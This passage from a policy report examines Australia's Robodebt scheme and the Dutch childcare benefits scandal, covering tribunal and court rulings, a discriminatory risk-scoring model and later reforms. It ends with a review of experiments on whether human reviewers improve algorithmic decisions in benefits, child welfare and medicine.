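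The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and grew quickly. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites Royal Commission evidence of 220,439 checks on recipients before 2017, 681,292 under a version that began in early 2017, and 247,459 under another that began in October 2018. That makes about 1.15 million checks, though not all led to a debt. Four fifths came after 2016, by which time the public was heavily criticising the scheme. The government eventually repaid about $746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off about $1.75 billion in debts, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

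### What tribunal members saw

Someone who disputed a Robodebt demand could apply free of charge to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that reviewed cases afresh. At the first of its two tiers, a member questioned the recipient in private, usually without anyone from the department present, and could cancel the debt.

Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members made 431 decisions in which they questioned the legal basis for averaging and were not satisfied that the debt was accurate. They accepted averaging in about 114 others. A ministerial statement, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the first figure at 424. On either count, members rejected averaging in nearly four out of five of the decisions where they took a position on it.

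The best known of these decisions came from Terry Carney, a law professor who had been a tribunal member for almost 40 years. Before his first Robodebt ruling, in March 2017, he asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and the written arguments it sent left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

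Carney could reach this conclusion without knowing what the recipient really earned. Someone who earned $26,000 in a year might have earned $1,000 every fortnight, $2,000 in half of the fortnights, or the same total in countless other patterns. The average can't show which pattern is true, and it doesn't become better evidence when the recipient can't find old payslips. Carney could therefore identify a systematic error from a single file by asking whether the department had proved its case, without the payroll records that Michigan's staff had lacked.

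Reviewers do not always find such errors. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, courts upheld a systematic error for years. In Australia, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that, unlike Carney, the tribunal members who accepted income averaging in 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. Those decisions are weak evidence that the legal question was close.

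### Why the rulings changed nothing

The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, partly to protect applicants' privacy. It usually published second-tier decisions, where both sides had to appear, but a case reached that tier only if someone appealed. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal. Those who had lost could, but most people who go to the tribunal have no lawyer. The department did not appeal against any of the rulings.

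The department's lawyers had reviewed Carney's first decision, which held that the method was unlawful, and found no grounds to challenge it. The department should then have ended the scheme, because if Carney had made no legal error, the method was unlawful. Instead, it cancelled the debt in that case and kept averaging everyone else's income, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the practice.

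It also failed to tell members who heard later cases about Carney's ruling, although Australian government bodies have a duty to litigate fairly, and Kyrou writes that it should have told them. Each recipient therefore had to win the same argument again, before a member who might not know that a colleague had already accepted it.

In May 2018 an official recommended in writing against appealing a ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. An appeal would have settled whether the scheme was legal.

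The rulings did not reach the people in the department who most needed to know about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

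That would have been about 33 decisions per person per year if divided equally. The staff had other work, but they only needed to read closely enough to pick out the few decisions in which the tribunal found the department's method unlawful, and to make sure a senior official saw them. The Royal Commission found that the two departments had no system for doing so. Nobody told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings, although the law required the secretary to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions.

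Poor communication explains only part of the failure, because in-house government lawyers had given officials the same warning. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Bundy had not read that advice either. She said it had been an extremely busy time and that she had assumed someone had resolved the issue.

In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment to the tribunal. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that anyone had made this decision to prevent scrutiny of Robodebt. Leaving the tribunal freed him to criticise the scheme publicly, and in 2018 he published an article calling averaging a "legal and moral injustice". The article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, whose draft advice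 that August also found averaging impermissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

### The price of losing

Conceding individual cases cost the government very little. It eventually repaid an average of just under $2,000 per person. At that rate, all 431 adverse decisions would have cost it about $840,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $746 million it collected and later had to return. People who went to the tribunal may have had larger debts than most, but even at ten times the average, the losses would have been only about 1% of the total.

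Losing an appeal in public could have ended the scheme. An agency that cared only about revenue would therefore accept every individual defeat and avoid any ruling that might apply to other people. US health insurers have a similar incentive to reverse the denials that patients appeal and leave the other denials in place.

The people who won got the right result, so the tribunal worked for them. But each concession also removed from the dispute someone who understood the error and was determined to contest it. The people still paying had not appealed, and many of them probably assumed that a government demand must be correct.

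This also makes a high reversal rate ambiguous. A department that loses most of its contested cases may be about to change its practice, or it may have decided that losing is cheaper than changing. An outsider could find out by checking whether new first decisions still contained the error that reviewers had rejected. For Robodebt, that check would have required access to the tribunal's unpublished decisions.

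### An investigation that cleared the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could examine the whole scheme. The office opened an investigation in early 2017, while the department paused Robodebt to fix problems with how it ran. In April, a month after Carney's first ruling, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department then resumed it.

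Officials had kept important information from the Ombudsman's investigators. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Wilson failed to tell the investigators about the 2014 legal advice when she met them in January 2017. The advice later reached them with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal from the one the government adopted.

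The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the other department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because some of its main evidence would not be admissible in a criminal court.

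The Ombudsman's investigation had an advantage over individual appeals because it did not depend on which recipients complained. But investigators relied on the department for documents and explanations, and their mistaken conclusion made an unlawful scheme look legitimate. Carney, a tribunal member with one file and no cooperation from the department, got closer to the truth because he treated the department's silence as a failure to prove the debt.

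### How the scheme ended

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Late that month the Federal Court found against the government in a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. The government also faced a class action, which it settled in 2020. It closed the scheme in June of that year.

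The government could not treat a public court ruling as one member's opinion about one debt, as it could with an unpublished tribunal decision. It agreed to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, so people who had never appealed got their money back, which separate tribunal victories had not achieved.

In its 2021 judgment on the class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court said the Commonwealth could have spared many people hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions", or appealed against them when it disagreed.

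The first class action settlement, worth $112 million, did not take account of evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of that, an average of $3,800 each. Robodebt was intended to save money, but it has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion. In September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

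### Making agencies respond to rulings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about tribunal decisions. The table shows the progress on each, as reported in the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024). The Department of Human Services is now called Services Australia.

| Recommendation | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|
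| Services Australia brings first-tier decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues to senior officials | Ongoing |
| Services Australia trains the lawyers who advise on tribunal decisions | Ongoing |
| The Department of Social Services brings significant decisions to its secretary | Implemented |
| The new tribunal publishes first-tier social security decisions with important legal or policy implications | Implemented |
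| The government revives the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how agencies make decisions | Ongoing |

Official counts of progress differ. *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, a Department of Social Services ministerial statement from about the same time, reports that Services Australia had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was leading. But an independent body had yet to give final assurance on 11 of them, so the statement may have counted some measures as implemented earlier than the government's table did.

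The largest change was a new tribunal, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT on 14 October 2024. Its president must by law tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues that appear in its cases. Senior members must look for such issues and report them to the president, whose annual report to Parliament must summarise what they did about them. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing.

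The president can also send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, at least one of them very senior. Other members must normally take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. The law also brings back the Administrative Review Council, which the previous government stopped funding in the same 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt.

In March 2024, Justice Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, said he was confident that these changes together would prevent another Robodebt. He thought that if the new rules had been in force, the tribunal would have acted against the scheme by March 2017. This is plausible, because the rules would have required senior members to look for the pattern that Carney's ruling exposed.

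Telling the agency would probably not have been enough, since officials had known about the legal problem since 2014. Publishing the rulings would have made more difference, because the department feared publicity and other recipients could have cited them. The department could still have tried to avoid a panel decision, since Kyrou acknowledges that an agency can first settle a case on terms that suit the applicant. The president could respond by alerting ministers and asking the council to investigate, but the council can only report and recommend.

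Agencies also have to learn from cases they settle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examines how four agencies with heavy tribunal caseloads use the results, and it found that they made particularly little use of cases that ended in a settlement. None of the four had published an agency-wide plan for learning from rulings, and only two had an internal one. The Ombudsman wrote that agencies sometimes seem to treat a ruling as relevant only to the case it decided and leave it to fairly junior lawyers.

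The Ombudsman recommended that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on trends in tribunal decisions, including how often the tribunal overturns an agency's decisions and how often the agency settles. Agencies would then set measurable goals for improvement and report progress to the agency head. For Robodebt, even a simple count of settled and lost cases, grouped by how the debt was calculated, would have shown that averaging was the problem.

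Services Australia's *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* commits the agency to a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes. The Department of Social Services has made a similar commitment to review rulings regularly. These commitments are useful, but the Robodebt lawyers also reviewed tribunal decisions. They considered whether the department had grounds to appeal, and nobody required them to consider what should happen to everyone else if it had none.

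Some of the Royal Commission's other recommendations have made less progress. In November 2024, the government was still working on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But the Australian Greens, an opposing party, said in a 2026 statement that the government had not restored a six-year limit on recovering old welfare debts (*Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*).

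A 2024 dispute over income apportionment, another method of assigning wages to benefit periods, suggests that agencies may still resist rulings they dislike. In August, the old tribunal's decision in *FTXB* cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by the method. On 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this significant for all government agencies and planned a separate publication on it.

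The old tribunal decided *FTXB*, so the case did not test the new panel. The department also disagreed openly with the ruling, which it had not done with Carney's. Anyone with an affected debt could find out that there was a ruling to rely on.

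## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: courts that upheld the error

Most of the Australian tribunal members who took a position on income averaging rejected it, but the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes accepted a flawed rule from 2011 until October 2019. The rule required parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs, sometimes a small part, to repay a whole year's benefit. More than 60 judges took part in the court's childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020. Unlike the Social Security judges, they applied one rule consistently, and the court has since apologised for it.

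The court is the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), which also advises the government on bills. It examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021).

### Losing a year's benefit over a few hundred euros

The Dutch childcare benefit dates from 2005. It covers between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, depending on their income, and parents pay the rest themselves. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays in advance and settles the amount afterwards.

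The law required parents to pay their own contribution and to have a valid contract with the carer, but it did not specify what should happen if they didn't. The benefits office decided that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid all of the year's costs was entitled to nothing.

In 2019 the average family claimed for €6,500 of childcare costs, received €4,700 and paid the other €1,800. Suppose a parent with those costs can prove she paid all but €300 of them. She has to repay the full €4,700 under the all-or-nothing rule, but would owe at most €300 under a proportional one. From 2012 the office usually paid the benefit straight to the childcare provider, so she might have to repay money that had never been in her account.

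The Council of State's review gives amounts from real cases. Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents risked having to repay the whole benefit, while a proportional rule would reclaim roughly the amount in the third column.

| Benefit year | Benefit | Amount not accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
| 2010 | €13,180 | €5,054 | 38% |
| 2013 | €16,561 | €3,101 | 19% |
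| 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | 14% |

For the first family the two rules give nearly the same result. For the last, the strict rule is about seven times as expensive.

The sums grew because the office had mostly paid out without checking between 2005 and 2009, then reclaimed several years at once. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim the full benefit. Parents on low incomes often owed the most because they had received the most.

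### The model that chose whom to check

The all-or-nothing rule was a legal interpretation, and officials could have applied it without a computer. From 2013, the office also used a program, the risk classification model, to select applications for staff to check. The model can't explain the whole scandal, because the court had already accepted the rule in 2011 and many of its cases concerned benefits from before 2010. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

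The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) inspected the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Every month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores.

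One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director told the regulator that not having it raised the score, but never enough on its own to make the score high. A scorecard from May 2018 added 8 points for applicants without Dutch nationality, subtracted 1 for those with it, and added 8 when nationality data were missing. The model did not use dual nationality, so it treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator later found that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory.

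Staff also used nationality outside the model. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

The office used a model to choose which applicants to check, and under the rule an applicant with a small gap in their receipts could lose a year's benefit. Suppose 5% of applicants in every group have such a gap, and the office checks 1% of applicants with Dutch nationality and 3% of those without it. Applicants without Dutch nationality are then three times as likely to lose a year's benefit, although they make no more mistakes. A judge who looked at one of their files would find a real gap in the receipts and no sign of the discrimination.

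### Checking a case without knowing why

An employee examined each application the model selected. The employee could compare the details with other records, phone the parent or ask for documents, and the office could hold back payment in the meantime. The tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in writing that the employee did not know why the model had selected a case.

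The Dutch staff knew that the model had flagged a case as risky but not why, so the suspicion could influence them even though they couldn't test it. Social Security, by contrast, hid from staff its predictions of which claimants would win, and hiding a program's output in this way can be sensible.

If an employee had seen that a family lived 60 kilometres from its nursery, she could have asked about that and closed the file. If she had seen that the parent's nationality had raised the score, she might have objected. Without knowing why the model had selected a file, she had to look for anything that might be wrong, and under the all-or-nothing rule a small defect was enough. Staff could therefore find a fault in many of the selected files even if the model had selected them for bad reasons. If the office then used those files as new examples of incorrect applications, it would have trained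 the model to select similar files.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to find faults. According to Amnesty International, it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Staff could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

The regulator didn't get a correct answer at first either. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the office's director admitted that this had been wrong or incomplete.

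### From the first appeals to October 2019

A parent who disagreed with a decision first had to object to the benefits office, which rarely held a hearing and made little use of objections to correct its mistakes. The parent could then appeal to a district court, and after that to the Council of State. The Council ruled in 1,591 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020, about 1,000 of them on decisions to cut the benefit to zero. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if each ruling had involved a different one of these parents, the Council would have heard fewer than 4% of them.

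The first of these zero-benefit cases, in 2011 and 2012, made the strict rule look reasonable. The parents could prove little or nothing, and one family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Dishonest childminding agencies had claimed benefits in some parents' names. The Council had issued just 22 rulings on the benefit by the end of 2010, so it had little idea what later cases would look like. It accepted the office's reading of the law and gave few reasons.

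From late 2012 it applied the same reading to parents who had proved part of their costs, and later to parents who had proved nearly all of them. The office argued that if parents who skipped their contribution had to repay only that amount, they would have no reason to pay it, because they were unlikely to get caught. This is a fair argument for some penalty, but the all-or-nothing rule based the penalty on the size of the benefit rather than the shortfall, so it was harshest on low-income families.

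The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the Council and ruled that benefits should be reclaimed in proportion to what parents had failed to prove. It set out its objections in a letter, which judges from both levels discussed at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council discussed the Rotterdam rulings internally but did not change its position. It never answered the letter, and its rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments. From 2014 to 2019 the Council issued another 981 childcare benefit rulings, over 60% of the total, although not all of them depended on this rule.

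District courts were sometimes less protective than the Council. In 2014, while pursuing clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven, the office abruptly stopped the benefits of 232 families. Those who appealed lost in the district court. Only a few continued to the Council, which ruled in their favour in March 2017. An official then wrote a memo about the ruling, but the tax authority did not act on it, much as Australian officials did not act on the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

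The Council also softened the strict rule in minor ways. In June 2016 it barred the office from going back more than five years or reclaiming benefits over rounding differences. From 2015 its judges increasingly encouraged settlements at hearings, and about 100 cases ended that way, with an acceptable result for the families. But the Council kept no record of the settlements and did not tell the district courts about them, and it now believes that they distracted it from changing the rule. As with Robodebt, concessions in individual cases helped keep the method in use, but here the judges helped arrange them, apparently with good intentions.

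On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the rule in two rulings. The office would have to consider proportionality both when it decided what a parent was entitled to and when it reclaimed money. The judges had changed their reading of the relevant provisions, which Parliament had not amended.

### Why the judges went along

In December 2020 a committee of the lower house of parliament published its inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), with a cover letter, *Parlementaire ondervraging Kinderopvangtoeslag* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The committee's chairman, Chris van Dam, said when presenting the report that the administrative courts had for years done much to sustain a harsh practice that the law did not require (*Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, 2020). He said they had reasoned away the general principles of good administration, which ought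 to protect people in trouble.

The head of the Council's judicial division, Van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge a court's legal reasoning. But the division then spent most of 2021 reviewing its own work and concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier. The district courts published a separate review that October. Many of their judges remembered the early cases as easy, because parents had no proof of payment at all and several courts had seen strong signs of deliberate abuse.

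The Council's explanation deserves some caution because its own staff carried out the review. The outside committee that supervised them had pressed for an account of the court's culture, but wrote that the reports of the internal interviews didn't give it a clear picture. Still, the review is fairly harsh on the court.

According to the Council, the judges believed that their own interpretation of the law, which required full repayment, left them no room to consider whether full repayment was fair. They debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016, but some later said that colleagues heavily emphasized legal uniformity and that it was hard to voice discomfort about the outcome of a particular case. This emphasis on uniformity helped keep the mistake in place, although uniformity is normally a virtue in a court and most of the reforms proposed for Social Security's judges aim to increase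 it.

The judges also misunderstood the consequences for parents. When they asked how parents would cope, the office's representatives always replied that parents could have a payment plan, unless they were guilty of intent or gross negligence. After 24 monthly instalments, the office would not collect the rest. The exception for intent or gross negligence covered far more families than the judges probably realised. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority automatically assumed one or the other whenever a parent it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000. The parents with the largest debts were therefore among the most likely to be refused a plan. Disputes about debt collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges saw little of what happened next.

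Few people outside the court were urging its judges to drop the rule. Between 2013 and 2015 the news was full of stories about benefit fraud, and members of parliament repeatedly demanded stricter enforcement. Parliament voted down a proposal to investigate how harshly the office was reclaiming money. Legal scholars hardly criticised the rule until the court had dropped it. The National Ombudsman did warn in 2017 about the treatment of the 232 families, but the Council had just ruled in favour of families in that group and probably did not think the criticism applied to it.

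### How an upheld error gains authority

Van Dam charged that the courts helped sustain the practice, which is more serious than failing to stop it. In this account, the benefits office chose a harsh reading of a law that left the question open. A parent with almost no proof appealed and lost, as she probably would have under a milder reading. But in rejecting her appeal, the Council approved the office's harsh reading and made it a precedent.

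Once the court had accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, the judge in the next case only had to ask whether the parent had proved all her costs. A parent who had proved most of them still lost, and her case became another precedent for the rule. Lawyers then had less reason to advise an appeal. An official with doubts, or a minister facing questions in parliament, could answer that the country's highest administrative court had approved the practice many times.

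Most of the court rulings upholding the rule relied on earlier rulings. Together they were therefore not much better evidence that the rule was correct than the first few, which concerned the most extreme cases. From outside, they looked like repeated confirmation, and they would have been strong evidence if hundreds of judges had each studied the law afresh and agreed.

The Council's review supports this argument about judges, but the effect on officials and lawyers is mostly inferred. The office might have continued the practice even if it had lost in court, as the Australian department did. But it changed its practice soon after the Council changed the rule, which suggests that the court's approval had mattered. Parliament and the press were also putting heavy pressure on the office by then, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the rulings.

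One defense of the judges is that the legislation itself was harsh. When the government proposed the general law on such benefits, the Council's advisory division warned that schemes on this scale needed a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The government left it out, and parliament rejected amendments to add one. The constitution also bars Dutch courts from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional. Legal scholars still disagree about the courts' old reading of the law, although most who have written about it think it was wrong. More scholars defend it for the provision on repayment than for the provisions on entitlement.

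This defence explains why the judges hesitated, but the law's wording did not require them to rule as they did. Years earlier, Rotterdam's judges had interpreted the same law as allowing proportionality, and the Council eventually did too. Not all the rulings were unjust. A parent who could prove nothing would have lost under either interpretation, and one of the families in the October 2019 cases would still have had to repay about half of its 2015 benefit.

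A better argument in the courts' favour is that they ended the practice. Unlike the Australian tribunal decisions, the two rulings of October 2019 changed the treatment of everyone, as the mistaken precedent had. The Council expressly allowed parents who had lost under the old rule to ask the office to reconsider. Ministers issued new instructions, and parliament added a hardship clause and a duty to consider proportionality. In 2020 the Council disposed of only nine childcare benefit cases. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues write in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* that the rulings put proportionality back at the centre of the Dutch debate about government and citizens.

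### Compensation and reform

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) lists a scheme to pay victims a lump sum quickly among the government's measures. Parents received €30,000, or more if they had lost more, and 19,000 had been paid by June 2021. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

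The government later proposed extending compensation to more groups. The advisory division of the Raad van State accepted the aim but warned that the extension would create more inequities between victims and might cause further delays. A lump sum cannot repair some of the harm. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, March 2025) examines the lasting effects on children whom the authorities had taken from affected families and placed in care.

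The Council's reviewers recommended that its judges ask an agency which other cases a ruling will affect, re-examine strict precedents from time to time, keep a record of settlements, and take account of criticism from the district courts. Asking about other cases would have helped most in 2011, when the judges wrote a rule for everyone after seeing mainly the worst cases.

None of this would have exposed the risk model. The Council published a non-exhaustive list of 20 kinds of childcare benefit dispute it had decided, and none concerns how the office chose whom to check. The regulator discovered the use of nationality after a tip-off in 2017 by demanding the scorecards, inspecting the computer systems and questioning staff. In November 2021 it decided to fine the tax authority, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), and Nextens reports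 that the fine was €2.75 million.

The government sought advice in 2025 on a bill to improve the benefits system, according to *Nader rapport inzake het voorstel van wet*. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

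## Experiments with people reviewing algorithmic recommendations

The Dutch officials checked applications without knowing why the model had selected them. Knowing the reason might have helped them catch more of the model's mistakes, but it might also have made them trust it more. The case records can't settle this because the staff weren't split into a group that was told the reason and a group that wasn't. Experiments can answer questions like this, including accidental ones, such as when a program breaks without its users knowing.

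### Green's argument against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues against relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

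According to Green, these documents let agencies use risky programs on the assumption that a person will correct errors and biases and consider individual circumstances. But he reads most research as suggesting that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong advice, and when they override a program they often replace a good recommendation with a worse one. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The policies therefore don't provide the protection that justified using the programs.

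He thinks the arrangement itself causes part of the problem. An agency usually buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had concerns about the program's errors and biases but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined the program more closely.

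Human oversight can also shift blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use the system.

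The argument about legitimacy would partly hold even if reviewers did their job well. Green points out that even excellent reviewers would make it harder to object to a tool that is unjust when it works as intended. His claim about what people can do is more open to dispute, because much of his evidence concerns whether they can improve on an algorithm that is working normally. People who are bad at that might still notice when the algorithm breaks.

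Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. Before adopting any other program, an agency would have to justify in writing that the decision suits an algorithm and that the program is accurate and fair. If staff are to oversee the program, the agency would also need evidence from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring how staff used the program afterward.

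This would bring the decision to the people responsible for it. It still depends on honest reports, which Robodebt's officials did not always give, and it takes time. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) also object to blanket rules on human review, but they worry that elaborate safeguards will block harmless tools, such as text recognition, while claimants wait months for a decision. They would match scrutiny to a tool's influence on decisions and have staff regularly check a random sample of its output.

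### A trial with benefits adjudicators

A recent trial in Colorado's unemployment agency came close to the kind of test Green wants. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of a tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers. If a worker says she quit because her workplace was unsafe, an adjudicator must find out what happened before deciding whether she qualifies for benefits. One language model suggested topics, and another turned the chosen topics into questions that the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

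Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts for real past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person or a program had written them.

The tool saved the eight adjudicators an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with its help. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made it look like a success.

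The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost completely rewrote it 1% of the time. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. That is encouraging, but the tool drafted questions, not rulings, and the researchers did not plant errors to test whether adjudicators would catch them. The participants were also fairly experienced, and managers had helped select them.

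The adjudicators also did well without the tool. Reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided questions in 56% of comparisons and the agency's original questions in 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, and they knew that researchers were studying their work and had no backlog to clear. Time and attention may have improved the questions more than the software did.

Two adjudicators seemed to benefit from the tool. They said it often suggested topics they might have missed, and their drafts, which had been weaker than their colleagues', were about as good when they used it. A result from two people is only weak evidence that such tools might reduce variation between adjudicators.

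The models were small versions of Llama 3, which the agency could run without letting claimants' data leave its systems. Much stronger models are available now, so software can probably draft questions better than it did in the trial. The trial can't show whether adjudicators would keep editing carefully if nearly every draft were good.

### Other recent trials

Two randomised trials in American child protection found that an algorithm's advice helped officials who kept the final decision. In the first, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomly varied whether workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The study, with a sample of 4,681, found that access cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%.

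An early analysis found that workers with access to the algorithm became less likely to investigate families it rated as high-risk and more likely to investigate low-risk ones, so they were not simply obeying it. They seem to have looked more closely at other information the tool pointed them to. The algorithm may have been more useful for directing their attention than for recommending what to do.

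The other trial covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Both trials compared people who had a tool with people who did not, so they show that the tools helped, but not how well people would have corrected a faulty tool.

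Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error that gives a dangerous case a mid-range score may therefore have little influence. A wrong extreme score is more likely to affect the decision, unless the attention it attracts leads someone to check the score.

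In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone. If that is common, average accuracy is a weak reason to have a doctor check the AI's output. A better reason is that the doctor may catch the unusual case in which the AI fails badly.

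### A child welfare score that broke

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child welfare staff false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to the county's hotline from before and after the county introduced a risk tool in August 2016.

The tool estimated the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could calculate a score as if a parent had no history with the county. Most of the resulting errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared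 them with those workers had seen.

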